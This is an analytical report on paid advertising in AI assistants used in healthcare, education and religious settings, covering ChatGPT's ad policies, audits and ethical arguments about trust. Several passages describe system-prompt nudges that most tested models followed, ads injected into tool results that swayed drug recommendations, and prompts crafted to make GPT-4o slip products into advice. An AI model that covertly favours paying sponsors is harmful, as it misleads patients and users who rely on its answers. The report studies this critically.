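# Advertising through AI in healthcare, schools and religious institutions: whether it is a distinct harm and how it could be governed

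## Advertising in AI assistants and what makes a setting sensitive

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary conversation, and some now show paid advertising. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that in May 2025 Google put advertisements into AI Overviews, the generated summaries in its search engine, on desktop computers. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began testing advertisements in February 2026. By the end of August 2026, its advertising revenue had reached a rate of $1 billion a year, according to a company figure cited in *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026).

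People use AI assistants for much more than shopping. In a poll by the health-policy organisation KFF (2026), 29% of US adults said they used AI chatbots for health information at least once a month. Students also use these tools for coursework, and believers ask them religious questions. Advertising is often criticised for deceiving people and exploiting their private information. The question is whether advertising through AI in healthcare, education and religious life does some further harm that would remain even if an advertiser did neither.

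A woman recovering from a knee operation asks the assistant in her hospital's app how to manage the stairs at home. A fourteen-year-old boy asks the assistant on his school laptop to explain quadratic equations. A man whose father has died asks the assistant on his parish's website which psalm would suit the funeral. Each gets a sound answer, along with the name of a company that paid to appear there. The woman sees a maker of knee braces, the boy a tutoring service, and the man a firm that sells memorial stones. Even if the brace is decent, the advertisement is clearly labelled, and nobody has passed on the woman's records, many people would still object. Others would consider it no worse than a poster in a waiting room. It is hard to say who is right without clarifying the terms, because "advertising through AI" and "sensitive" each cover several quite different things.

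In this report, advertising means a message, placement or recommendation that someone pays for in order to change what a person buys, uses or believes. If a hospital's assistant recommends a brace because the physiotherapists think well of it, the recommendation is not advertising, because nobody paid for it, even if the manufacturer gains a lot. The definition does include paid messages for good causes, such as a charity's message urging people to get their blood pressure checked.

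### Four routes from a payment to a person

The most visible route is the display advertisement, which is labelled and appears beside or below the assistant's answer without forming part of it. ChatGPT uses this kind. *CHO-Bench* (2026), a study of how these advertisements are ranked, explains that an advertiser submits a card with a title, a description and an image, and adds "context hints", which are plain-language notes on what the product is, who might want it and when. The brace maker might write that its product suits people recovering from joint surgery. When a conversation seems to fit, the eligible advertisements enter an auction that takes into account both relevance to the conversation and the size of the bid. It is a second-price auction, so the runner-up's bid sets what the winner pays. The winning card then appears below the answer. According to OpenAI's help page, *Ads in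 ChatGPT*, all this runs on separate systems from the chat model, and by default the model has no access to the card. The advice about the stairs should therefore be the same whether or not the brace maker has bid.

A sponsored recommendation is a paid preference for a product inside an assistant's answer. The assistant's operator can arrange this in the system prompt, the standing instructions to the model that users normally do not see. One line telling the model to favour a certain brace would be enough. *Just Ask for a Table* summarises an experiment in which most of 23 models went along with this kind of nudge. The operator could label the recommendation as sponsored, but the label would not tell readers which products were left out because their makers did not pay.

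Advertising can also reach the model before it reaches the person, because assistants read web pages, open documents and use outside tools, any of which may contain it. *Ads for Agents* (2026) examines one version, in which servers that supply tools to AI models put advertisements into the results they return. In this case the brace maker pays the owner of a website or tool, and the hospital that runs the assistant may not know about it. Labelling an advertisement does not guarantee that the model will disregard it. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports a test in which a clearly labelled drug advertisement raised the share of answers choosing that drug from 35% to 47.6%.

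The last route is through training. A language model learns from text that includes reviews, forum posts and marketing copy, and it may mention a brand ahead of its rivals if that brand appears often and favourably there. Usually nobody has paid for this, so it is not advertising, but it becomes advertising if the brace maker commissions hundreds of articles in the hope that future models will learn from them. This is the most speculative of the four routes and probably the hardest to police, because there is no separate message to label. *Advertising in AI systems* (Wu and Bao, 2025) identifies the underlying difficulty, which is that the outputs of AI systems lack clear provenance.

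Simon's *Advertising was always going to come for AI chatbots* places the possibilities on a spectrum from obvious to hidden, with banner-like blocks at one end and, at the other, a coffee brand that tops the assistant's list because it pays. The spectrum is helpful, but it also matters who could stop each route. OpenAI can switch off its cards at any time. A hospital can check its own system prompt for paid preferences, but it has much less control over the content of the web pages its assistant reads, and none over what went into the model's training.

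The large companies' published positions mostly concern visible advertising. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) compiled these positions as of May 2026. OpenAI and Microsoft said they keep paid advertisements separate from the assistant's response, Google had paid advertisements in its AI search, and Anthropic had committed to keeping Claude free of advertising, including unrequested product placement in its answers.

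### What ChatGPT's rules allow

ChatGPT is the best case to follow in detail because OpenAI publishes its advertising rules and has changed them several times within a year. OpenAI announced the launch of its test on 9 February 2026 in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). The test covered logged-in adults in the United States on the Free and low-cost Go plans. Subscribers to the Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise and Education plans would see no advertisements, and Free users could opt out of them in exchange for fewer messages a day. OpenAI excluded anyone who said they were under 18 or whom its systems predicted to be. It also kept advertisements away from "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics."

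The plans without advertisements have not changed. OpenAI announced advertising pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand in March, and by August it had launched advertisements in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. AdExchanger reported in *ChatGPT ads have begun showing up for logged out users* that advertisements have also begun to reach people who are not logged in. Advertising buyers had been struggling to spend their budgets because ChatGPT offered too few advertising slots.

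The most important change for healthcare came in April, when OpenAI stopped blocking advertisements by default in conversations about medical, legal or financial advice, according to the changelog in its *Ad policies* (2026). A spokesperson confirmed the change to Marketing Brew and called the new approach more precise (*ChatGPT is making room for ads from regulated verticals*). OpenAI's February announcement is still online with its original sentence about health, which doesn't match the new policy, as Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* pointed out in August.

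The 20 November 2026 version of OpenAI's advertising rules keeps advertisements out of health conversations mainly when they concern a particular person. OpenAI bars advertisements where the conversation involves a sensitive health condition of the user, a relative or a close friend, or serious mental distress in a specific person. It also bars them around grief, loneliness, housing trouble, serious money trouble and unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT. The company's systems weigh the subject, how central it is, and whether someone has disclosed a sensitive situation; a passing mention need not count. As the rules are worded, an advertisement could follow a question about whether people usually take statins in the evening, because the user has disclosed nothing about anyone's health, but one should not appear if he adds that his father had a heart attack last week.

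Separate rules govern who may advertise. OpenAI now approves some US health advertisers case by case. Eligible categories include hospitals and urgent care, health insurance, dental and vision services, medical tests, consumer medical devices and apps, dietary supplements, minimally invasive cosmetic procedures, and disease awareness campaigns, but not prescription medicines. The company refuses advertisements for experimental therapies and for invasive or high-risk procedures. Outside the United States, it generally refuses all healthcare advertising.

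OpenAI can accept a category of advertiser and still bar its advertisements from conversations on certain topics, because it checks the two separately. It reviews the company and its product before an advertisement runs, then checks whether each conversation is suitable. Approval lets a hospital compete for places in suitable conversations but does not guarantee it a place in any of them. A user who asks which nearby clinics open on Sundays may see the hospital's card, but a user who describes her own chest pains should see no advertisements at all. Similarly, an online betting company cannot advertise in a conversation about planning a holiday, even though the topic is acceptable, because OpenAI does not accept betting companies.

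The logic is sound, but the line gets thin in practice. People who look up cardiologists mostly have a reason to do with a heart, their own or a relative's, and whether the rules protect them may depend on whether they happen to mention it. (Whether rules about topics are adequate at all is a matter for the later discussion of rules for hospitals, schools and places of worship.)

Hospitals have already started to advertise within these limits. On 24 November 2026 WebMD Ignite, a marketing business owned by Internet Brands, announced a service to help US health systems (groups of hospitals and clinics under common management) advertise in ChatGPT. According to *WebMD Ignite Introduces ChatGPT Advertising Offering for Health Systems* (Pennic, 2026), WebMD Ignite developed the service with OpenAI and plans and runs the campaigns, taking account of which departments a client wants to grow. OpenAI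 alone decides which advertisers to accept, which advertisements to approve and where they appear. Advertisers get no access to individual conversations, and advertisements still cannot appear in sensitive discussions of personal health. The first campaign promotes cardiology at an academic medical centre and is testing different wordings, areas and types of eligible conversation.

None of this breaks OpenAI's rules. But a campaign to fill a cardiology department came only nine and a half months after an announcement that kept advertisements away from health, so anyone who relies on a platform's current policy runs the risk that it can change quickly.

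### What the measurements show

Rules describe what a company intends, and two sets of outside measurements give some idea of what people have actually seen. The marketing-data firm SE Ranking, which sells a tool for tracking advertisements in ChatGPT, ran 50,006 commercial prompts in the United States on 23 July 2026 and got an advertisement on 25.94% of them. The rate for prompts it classed as healthcare was slightly higher, at 28.69%. Search Engine Journal is rightly cautious about this number, because SE Ranking did not publish the prompts and they were commercial queries rather than personal accounts of illness. The result therefore does not show that advertisements appeared where OpenAI forbids them, but it does show that by July they commonly appeared on commercial questions about health.

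The other measurement is an academic audit that Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa wrote with Ro Encarnación and published in August 2026. Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa (2026) presented it to a wider public that October in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*, for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* describes the design. In this "sock puppet audit", the researchers invented users, had them hold conversations, and recorded which advertisements appeared. They created 91 accounts to represent people of different incomes and racial or ethnic groups, based on neighbourhood characteristics. From 335 prompts and more than 127,000 conversations, they collected 3,602 advertisements by 191 advertisers, or about one advertisement for every 35 conversations. This is far below SE Ranking's rate, but I would not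 read much into the gap, since SE Ranking chose commercial prompts on purpose.

The main finding, according to Communicate Online, was that the odds of receiving an advertisement fell by about 2% for every additional $1,000 of median household income associated with an account. If that relation holds evenly across the whole income range, a $50,000 difference would lower the odds by nearly two thirds (0.98 to the power of 50 is about 0.36), though this estimate is approximate because the published 2% is rounded. The researchers found no statistically significant relation with race, but warned that their sample was too small to settle the point. The advertisements were mostly unremarkable. Roughly 57% came from retail and information companies, and all were clearly separated from ChatGPT's answers.

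The audit cannot explain the income pattern, which could come from advertisers' targeting or from differences in what the simulated users talked about. It does not show that OpenAI aims advertisements at poorer people. The pattern is still concerning because, in the KFF poll, lower-income adults were more likely to give cost and access barriers as a reason for seeking health information from social media or AI. If both results hold up, the people with the fewest other places to ask may also see the most advertising.

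### Who provides the assistant

The woman with the new knee could ask an assistant her question about the stairs in any of three arrangements, and arguments about "AI in healthcare" often fail to distinguish them.

An institutional deployment is an AI system that a hospital, school or religious body provides or endorses for the people it serves. The app in the opening example is one. The hospital chose the app, has its name on it, and can be asked to answer for what appears there.

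A professional's own tool is an assistant that a surgeon, teacher or priest has chosen for their work. The professional sees the advertisement, but someone else lives with the result. If a surgeon asks a free assistant which braces last longest, an advertisement for one brand may appear below the answer, and the patient will never know.

At home, the woman may use ChatGPT for the same purpose, a consumer assistant she chose herself. OpenAI offers products for both hospitals and consumers. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT for Healthcare* describes a workspace for clinicians, researchers and administrators, released in the same week as a health service for consumers. The consumer version can now draw on medical records from hospital systems, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. So she could get much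 the same advice, based on the same records, without the hospital having any say in what appears next to it.

### Topic, person and setting

OpenAI's rules are based mainly on the topic and the person. A sensitive topic, such as illness or religion, is sensitive wherever it comes up. A sensitive person is someone who needs more protection than most, such as a child or an adult in crisis, whatever they are talking about. Ji and colleagues mention a bill by the US senator Edward Markey that takes a similar approach and would ban chatbot advertising to minors.

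A sensitive setting, by contrast, is a place or relationship in which people depend on an institution for care, teaching or spiritual guidance and expect it to serve them. ChatGPT's rules have no category for such settings. The closest they come is a list of plans without advertisements, which protects a university's students if the university has bought Edu accounts. In the opening example, the rules would cover the bereaved man because of his grief, but not because he is a parishioner. OpenAI's list of conversations in which advertisements are barred does not include an uncontentious question about the date of Easter. It does not include algebra either, and OpenAI accepts advertisements for education products, so the boy's protection depends entirely on his age and his account.

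The same hospital can contain both sensitive and ordinary settings. A visitor who orders at a café screen and gets a paid suggestion for a brand of iced coffee knows that they are buying a drink. An inpatient with diabetes might ask the assistant at her bedside what she may eat tonight and be given the name of a brand that pays the hospital. Her question is also about food and drink, but it falls inside the sensitive setting because she is asking the hospital as the institution responsible for her care. Some cases are less clear. If the hospital's app tells a patient where to get coffee and the café has paid for the mention, this looks close to harmless, but the reply appears in the same window and under the same logo as the advice about her wound.

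When a university student asks about a statistics exercise, neither the topic nor the person is sensitive, because she is an adult. She sees no advertisements on an Edu account, though she may see them on a Free account she opened for herself, which is an arrangement between her and OpenAI. The case is harder when a lecturer tells the class to use ChatGPT for an assignment and the university has not paid for accounts. The students then open Free accounts and see advertisements next to required work. This is best treated as an institutional deployment because their teacher has endorsed the tool on the university's behalf, even though OpenAI has no obvious way of knowing about it. A student can decline the advertisements, but OpenAI then allows her fewer messages and withholds some features, so she has less help with the same assignment.

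If a diocese supplies a prayer app, the user's relationship with the church comes with it, so the setting is as sensitive at home as in church. If a start-up sells the app with no religious body behind it, the definition of a sensitive setting is harder to apply, because the user depends on a company and not on an institution that owes him guidance. It seems reasonable to go by what the app offers. A calendar of saints' days is an ordinary consumer product, but there is less reason to treat an app that way if it invites people to confess and tells them what to do next, because it asks them to rely on it as they would on a priest.

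If a pupil asks about running shoes on a laptop issued by his school, a rule based on topics would allow an advertisement, even though he is a child in a school setting. If he is signed in to an account that OpenAI has identified as a minor's, he will see no advertisements. His protection is much less certain if he is not signed in, because OpenAI predicts age partly from an account's history and behaviour and has little evidence of his age without one. Its safeguard for logged-out users is that advertisements must suit all audiences. An advertisement for running shoes meets that requirement, so it could well reach him during a lesson. The school can prevent this by buying accounts without advertisements or by blocking logged-out use, but neither he nor his parents control the laptop's settings.

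## What remains wrong with an honest advertisement

Existing law already covers most complaints about advertising. Consumer-protection law applies if a company lies about its product or hides the fact that it paid for a recommendation, and privacy law applies if a hospital hands a patient's records to a marketing firm. Advertising through AI does a distinct harm in hospitals, schools and churches only if a reasonable objection remains when the advertisement is true, clearly labelled, respectful of privacy and for a good product. We can call this the honest-advertisement test.

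A distinct harm doesn't have to be large, and this one may well be smaller than the harm of being lied to. It doesn't have to be unique to AI either, since a paid poster in a consulting room might cause the same harm, though an AI assistant also answers questions in the hospital's name.

OpenAI's promises about ChatGPT come fairly close to this standard. In the University of Sydney's *OpenAI will put ads in ChatGPT* (2026), Raffaele Ciriello, who teaches business information systems, doubts that the promises will hold up under commercial pressure. He may be right, but he is predicting that the advertising will stop being honest, and the test is what would be wrong with it if it stayed honest.

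Some of the most alarming examples are of limited use for the same reason. In *Fake Friends and Sponsored Ads*, Erickson (2025) imagined a user who tells ChatGPT about low motivation, despair and feelings of worthlessness. He used carefully crafted prompts to get the free GPT-4o model to work a "refreshing Pepsi", the antidepressant Lexapro or Grey Goose vodka into otherwise ordinary advice. He says he is not claiming that such replies already occur on their own. They are thought experiments and don't show how often anything like this happens.

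Erickson's thought experiments mostly illustrate familiar wrongs. Vodka is a bad product for a depressed person. The Pepsi and Lexapro replies pass off advertising as advice, though he grants that Lexapro might help this user. A single line for Serta mattresses, set apart below the answer, is much closer to an honest advertisement. He judges it mildly and thinks society would be relieved if advertising went no further. His broader worry is the "fake friend dilemma", in which users believe that an assistant is acting in their interest when it has other goals. A clear label seems to solve much of this, because the user then knows about the other goal. Whether a label is enough is less clear when the "friend" is the user's own hospital.

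### A heart patient and a labelled card

Suppose a man goes home after a heart attack. He asks his hospital's assistant whether he will have to take cholesterol tablets for the rest of his life, and he gets a sound answer. Below it is a card, marked as an advertisement, for a newer cholesterol-lowering injection. Regulators have approved the drug for patients like him, everything on the card is accurate, and the drug would suit him. The hospital shows the same card to everyone who asks about heart disease, and the manufacturer learns nothing about him. He mentions the drug to his cardiologist, she prescribes it, and his cholesterol falls. (OpenAI would refuse this advertisement because it is for a prescription medicine, but a hospital with its own assistant could set its own policy.)

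If the hospital removed the label, the recommendation would look like part of its answer. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence, the covert subversion of another person's decision-making power. They consider "native advertising", which imitates the content around it, an especially clear case because readers need special vigilance to notice it and judge it for what it is. The man would therefore have a serious complaint about the unlabelled recommendation, even though the drug is good for him. Once the hospital restores the label, this definition no longer covers the card, so anyone who still objects needs another account of what is wrong.

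If the card is labelled but exaggerates how many heart attacks the drug prevents, it is wrong because it deceives. A card could also manipulate patients using only true statements. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), Robert Noggle's survey of the philosophical debate for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, cites evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation when they hear that 90% survive it than when they hear that 10% die. It also notes that merely selecting which accurate information to present might be manipulative. An advertiser who exploited either technique would also fail the test, so an honest card has to present the evidence as fairly as the cardiologist would.

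Next, suppose the drug is wrong for him because of another illness. If the drug injures him, the objection is to the injury. If his cardiologist spots the problem in time, he is unhurt but may still have a complaint. *Negligence Without Harm* (Adar and Perry, 2023) argues that exposing someone to a foreseeable and unreasonable risk wrongs them even if no injury follows. This matters in practice because a hospital that shows one card to all its heart patients can expect the drug to be wrong for some of them. But this is an objection to the danger, so it no longer applies if the cardiologists reliably catch the unsuitable cases.

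If the same honest card appeared on a weather website instead of in the hospital's assistant, the man could see it while checking for rain, ask his cardiologist about it and end up with the same prescription. Some people would still object, because they dislike any advertising of prescription drugs to the public, but they would hardly say that the weather website had let him down, since it owed him only a forecast. The changes to the label, the truth and the drug each added a fault to the honest advertisement, but moving it to the website seems to remove one. That is the best reason to think that the honest advertisement had a fault, and that the fault has to do with the hospital.

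It also matters whether the man is free to go elsewhere. So far he could have phoned the ward or asked another assistant. If the hospital closes its phone line and puts his discharge instructions and follow-up bookings in the app, he can no longer avoid the advertising without giving up part of his care. That compulsion is a further objection, and it is especially important for pupils. But even when he is free to leave, the hospital has duties to him as a patient that a weather website does not have, and those duties apply while he is using the app.

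### The argument and its weak points

The intuition that the hospital has done something wrong can be set out as an argument:

1. An institution that provides an assistant for care, teaching or spiritual guidance invites people to rely on it.
2. People who accept the invitation lower their guard.
3. A paid message serves the aim of whoever paid for it.
4. By showing the message in the assistant, the institution uses the reliance it invited to deliver it.
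5. Using people's reliance in this way wrongs them, even if the message is honest and the purchase turns out well.

An honest advertisement can therefore wrong the person who sees it. Critics dispute each premise, and the first needs the most revision.

In *Disappointed Yet Unbetrayed*, Hinchman argues that people who invite trust offer others a reason to depend on them, and take on an obligation by doing so. A hospital seems to invite trust when it puts its name on an assistant and tells patients to bring it their questions. *Advising as Inviting to Trust* (2020) opens by distinguishing between helping someone act on a reason he already has and giving him a new one. The heart patient already had a reason to lower his cholesterol. If his hospital recommends a particular drug, he gains a reason to choose that drug which the manufacturer's word alone could not give him.

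O'Neil (2017), in *Betraying Trust*, denies that an invitation is enough. In his example, Andy needs someone to feed his laboratory mice while he is at a conference. Sara tells him to go and says she plans to feed them, but she reserves the right to change her mind. O'Neil thinks she now owes Andy some protection from loss, but not the feeding itself, because she could instead warn him in time or find someone else. If she had promised to feed the mice, she would owe him that whether or not he trusted her. O'Neil concludes that betraying someone's trust always involves breaking some other obligation.

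This is awkward for the case against the hospital, whose position is much like Sara's. It invited the man to rely on its answers and used a label to warn him that the card was something else. He also lost nothing. The best reply is to accept O'Neil's point and supply the missing obligation. Doctors already have one, since courts treat them as fiduciaries, people who must act in another's interest, even though they often only give advice, as Laby points out in *Advisors as Fiduciaries*. The argument is then only as strong as the prior duty, so it is strongest for a hospital, less certain for a parish website, and weak for a prayer app with no religious body behind it.

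The claim that people lower their guard has better support. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, Nguyen describes a kind of trust in which people stop asking whether something will do its job. A climber who trusts a rope stops thinking about whether it will hold, and people can trust a search engine in the same way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on trust, people who monitor and constrain others may rely on them but do not trust them.

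The obvious objection is that a label makes people wary again. Some philosophers doubt that there was ever much to be wary of. According to Noggle's survey, Robert Arrington argued in 1982 that advertising very seldom manipulates people, and Michael Phillips used a large body of evidence in 1997 to argue that its critics vastly overestimate its power. Both wrote long before advertising reached AI assistants, so their conclusions may not apply there. On Nguyen's account, a label could also work only in part, because trust is a disposition that a moment's doubt can interrupt without ending. The man may question what the card says and still assume that his hospital would not take money from the maker of a poor drug. Experiments are needed to show whether people reason like this.

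Even if the label works perfectly, the man has to watch for salesmanship while he asks his own hospital about his heart. Part of the value of a hospital is that patients don't have to do this. Nguyen thinks that because our minds are limited, we have to leave many things unquestioned to cope. So either the advertiser benefits from the man's trust or the card makes him wary, and both leave him worse off so that the hospital can earn advertising revenue. The harm from one card is slight, but it grows if he has to check every answer for signs of a sponsor.

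Hinchman's work suggests that it matters who paid for a message, even when the payer's aim coincides with the reader's, because trust depends on a person's reasons as well as her actions. He describes someone who does exactly what another person trusted her to do, but only because she was coerced. She has betrayed the trust, though she has not disappointed it. In the hospital, the manufacturer wants the man to take a drug that is good for him, and the cardiologist is also working for money. But the man saw the card because the manufacturer bought the space, and he would have seen it even if a rival drug had been slightly better for him. The cardiologist's salary normally stays the same whichever drug she recommends.

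This reply does not work for every paid message. A charity might pay the hospital to remind patients to have their blood pressure checked. If the hospital would have sent the reminder anyway, the charity's money has not changed what patients hear, and there is little to object to. If the hospital dropped a more useful reminder to make room for it, the objection still applies, even though the cause is good. A useful test for any paid message is therefore whether the institution would have shown it for free.

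A defender of the hospital can also deny that it used the man's reliance at all. Newspapers print advertisements beside their reporting without betraying their readers, and the hospital merely rented out space below an answer that the manufacturer could not change. This is the best argument for the display advertisement, and a strong one, but the reply depends on what the manufacturer is paying for. It is paying partly for the audience, since the assistant reaches many people with heart disease, but a billboard opposite the cardiology entrance would reach many of them too. If the manufacturer would pay more to reach the same patients through the assistant, it must expect to gain something that the billboard cannot provide.

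Some of that extra value may come from timing, because the man sees the card while he is thinking about his treatment. Some may come from the hospital's good name, and only this part clearly supports the premise. Ciriello expects advertisements beside personalised guidance to influence people more than the same ones seen while browsing. He reasons that people confide in chatbots and consult them when making decisions, but he offers no measurements. If the hospital's name added nothing, the card would be little worse than the billboard.

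The last premise, that using people's reliance can wrong them even if they benefit, faces the most resistance from philosophers. The objection is that the man is better off and so has nothing to complain about. Noggle finds few if any defenders of the general view behind this, that manipulation is wrong only when and because it harms its target. People still argue about whether steering others towards choices that are good for them is manipulative, which would make no sense if the benefit settled the matter. *Online Manipulation* also accepts that manipulation can advance a person's interests, but argues that the deeper harm is the loss of autonomy, the capacity to make one's own choices.

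However, an honest card is probably not manipulation, so its critics cannot simply borrow the reasons for thinking that manipulation is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several of these reasons, and most of them fit the card badly:

- The appeal to autonomy runs into an argument by Sarah Buss, who holds that even manipulation usually leaves people to make their own choice. The man chose freely, with accurate information and a cardiologist to advise him.
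- Massimo Renzo argues that manipulators use people as a means by turning their own reasoning against them. The card gave the man good reasons, and he responded to them sensibly.
- Michael Klenk describes manipulation as influencing people without caring whether the method shows them real reasons. That would fit a hospital that sold space to any bidder, but not one that vetted each advertisement with care.
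- Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation is wrong, when it is, because it violates the terms of the relationship between the two people. This fits much better, because it explains why the hospital and the weather website differ.

Greenspan's suggestion also helps answer a more radical objection. Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is not wrong as such, and that wrongful cases always infringe some independent right. On her view, the card is wrong only if it infringes such a right, a condition very close to O'Neil's demand for a prior obligation. Patients plausibly have a right to be addressed for their own sake when their hospital addresses them as patients. An advertisement infringes that right even if it brings welcome news. Similarly, a friend who openly took a commission on every restaurant he recommended would deceive nobody, but the people he advised could fairly complain that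 friends don't behave this way.

The man might agree to different terms. People can usually release others from duties owed to them, and he might prefer a free assistant with advertising to none at all. His agreement should count for a good deal if he understood the terms and could refuse without losing any care, but for much less if he clicked through a notice on the day he was discharged.

So the argument is strongest when it rests mainly on what institutions owe people and only secondarily on manipulation. It is fairly convincing where an institution already has a duty to put someone's interests first, and it weakens as that duty becomes less definite. Those who think a hospital owes patients only accurate advice and safe treatment can consistently reject it.

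### Bad outcomes, wrongs and damaged institutions

"Harm" can mean several things in this debate, and each needs a different kind of evidence. The simplest is a bad outcome. If another patient sees the card and spends thousands on the injection when cheap tablets would have worked as well, she is worse off, and researchers could in principle count cases like hers.

The heart patient complains of a wrong that led to no bad outcome. Some areas of law recognise such wrongs, including trespass. *Intentionally Inflicted Physical Harms* reprints a ruling about someone who deliberately entered another person's land to survey it. The court held that marking the trees would affect only the degree of the injury, because "it is the entry that constitutes the trespass." The owner did not have to show any damage. The comparison with the hospital is imperfect because the limits of a hospital's duty are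 much vaguer than the boundaries of land. Negligence law is also less generous than trespass, and Adar and Perry complain that it gives people no claim if the risk they faced never materialised. So even if the hospital wronged the man, he may have no case to bring.

Whether a wrong of this kind matters depends partly on one's moral theory. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) gives two grounds for condemning manipulation. On Kantian grounds, it insults people's dignity and fails to respect their autonomy. On welfarist grounds, which concern how well people's lives go, it replaces their choices with those of outsiders who probably know less about their situation. A welfarist has little reason to object on behalf of the heart patient, who did well on a drug that his own cardiologist approved, and would have to look for harm to other patients or to the hospital itself. A Kantian has more reason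 to object, but still needs the point about the terms of the relationship, because the card was truthful and left the patient free to choose.

The hospital may suffer damage that no single user suffers. Suppose that after a few years the manufacturer's payments cover the salaries of two cardiology nurses. A new trial then favours a cheaper rival, and the staff take longer than they otherwise would to update the assistant's answer about cholesterol. Every patient still gets a defensible answer, and nobody can show that the money caused the delay. Yet the hospital's advice now deserves less trust, even from patients who turned the advertising off, because they read the same answers as everyone else.

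The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026) comes close to describing this problem. It argues labels are of limited use because people cannot check whether a company has subtly adjusted answers to favour a product, and it warns of trusted sources being "quietly optimized for corporate profit". Susser and colleagues also think the damage from manipulation extends to public institutions, although they are mainly concerned with democracy. Both works argue from incentives without measuring a decline in any hospital or school, so damage to these institutions is plausible but unproven.

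Asking patients whether they trust the hospital might not reveal this decline, because their confidence could stay high while the advice got worse. Their confidence could also collapse while the advice stayed sound, if seeing the advertisements made them suspicious of it. To find out whether the hospital still deserves their trust, researchers would have to examine the answers and what the hospital stood to lose by changing them.

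If an honest advertisement does wrong someone, there are three main possible reasons. The first is divided loyalty, where an adviser owes advice to one party and takes money from another to influence it. The second is captivity, where people cannot avoid a message without giving up something they need or have to attend. The third is a change of purpose, where using a practice such as teaching or worship to sell things alters the practice.

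## Divided loyalty: healthcare and the adviser paid by a seller

An adviser can have divided loyalty without giving bad advice. If the maker of the cholesterol injection paid the heart patient's cardiologist $500 for every patient she put on it, her loyalty would be divided even if she prescribed exactly as before. Many other incentives in medicine do not divide loyalty. A surgeon paid for each operation has a reason to operate too often, which is a serious problem, but no seller is paying her to prefer one brand of artificial hip.

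The honest card in the hospital's assistant is harder to judge, because the manufacturer bought the space below the answer but could not change the answer. Medicine has long dealt with advisers paid by sellers, and its rules give some idea of how much of the objection applies to the card.

### Advice that patients cannot check

The woman with the new knee will find out within a week whether her brace slips. The heart patient can't judge his injection that way. If he takes it for ten years and never has a second heart attack, he can't tell whether the drug prevented one, whether cheap tablets would have worked as well, or whether he would have been fine without either. If he does have another heart attack, the drug may still have been the right choice. Economists call such a purchase a credence good, meaning that buyers can't judge its quality even after using it. Trials can show a drug's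 average effect across thousands of patients, but they can't show what it did for him.

Not all medicine is like this, since patients usually know whether a painkiller has worked. But a patient who can't judge the treatment has to judge the adviser, and it matters a great deal whether she is working for him. A sponsorship label helps him less than it would help a shopper. A shopper who dislikes a sponsored coffee will ignore the sponsor next time, but the heart patient gets no such feedback. He knows that somebody paid, but not whether the payment changed the advice, so he can't correct for it. AI may add to the difficulty. *Advertising and large language models* warns that patients may mistake an assistant's commercially influenced answer for expert consensus.

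Regulators have much the same problem. A cardiologist who took $500 per patient could defend nearly every prescription, because the injection is a reasonable drug for many people with heart disease, and nobody could easily show that the money had changed a particular decision. This is probably one reason medicine's rules tend to target the payment without requiring proof of bad advice.

### What medicine already forbids

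The most general norm is the doctor's duty to act in her patients' best interests. That duty doesn't settle whether she may accept a free lunch from a drug company, because she can accept it and sincerely believe that her judgement is unaffected.

Professional codes of ethics are more specific, and typically tell doctors to refuse gifts that could influence their choice of treatment. They also restrict the sale of products to patients, because a doctor who sells vitamins from her consulting room is both adviser and seller, and her patients may find it awkward to say no. Attitudes to gifts have hardened during the careers of doctors still in practice. *Are Physicians Easy Prey?* (Ziegelstein, 2026) describes the lunches that drug companies used to sponsor, with branded pens on the tables. It also cites a twenty-year-old article in the medical journal *JAMA* that recommended barring drug makers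 from directly financing doctors' continuing education.

The US federal Anti-Kickback Statute makes it a felony to knowingly offer, seek or accept anything of value in return for recommending or arranging purchases that government health programmes pay for. Prosecutors do not have to prove that any patient got the wrong drug, so the law already prohibits some payments that leave every patient well treated. This is close to the objection critics of the honest card make. The parallel is imperfect because the statute also protects public money, and a payment that inflates Medicare's bills is objectionable even if it does not damage trust.

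The strictest rules ban all advertisements for prescription drugs to the public, even honest ones. The consumer advocacy organisation Public Citizen counts only two developed countries, the United States and New Zealand, that allow such advertising freely. Canada permits "reminder" advertisements that name a drug but make no claims about what it does. The European Union and the United Kingdom allow promotion only to health professionals. There, the heart patient's card would be unlawful on any website, including the weather site. These bans therefore only indirectly support the idea that a hospital owes its patients a special duty. They rest mainly on the premise that laypeople are badly placed to judge a drug from an advertisement.

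The United States arrived at its more permissive position in stages. Drug advertisements first appeared on television in the early 1980s but were extremely rare, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required each one to include a long summary of risks. In 1997 the agency let broadcast advertisements give a shorter statement of the main risks and refer viewers to other sources for the rest. Annual spending on advertising drugs to the public rose from about $1.3 billion in 1998 to $8 billion in 2024.

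The FDA has begun to tighten the rules again. In September 2025 it announced a crackdown on deceptive drug advertising, aiming to return to the situation before 1997. It has since sent more warning letters, asked Congress for wider powers, and proposed that radio and television advertisements disclose all the relevant risks within the advertisement.

Public Citizen considers this inadequate and petitioned the agency in 2026 for an outright ban. The FDA does not approve advertisements before they run, so a misleading one can stay on air for months or years before the agency sends a warning letter. Oversight is weaker online. Of the 40 warning letters the responsible FDA office sent between 2017 and 2023, only seven dealt with sponsored posts on social media, and the agency's draft guidelines for internet advertising date from 2014. Public Citizen predicts that AI-guided advertising, which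 can draw on a patient's preferences and purchases, will make monitoring even less feasible.

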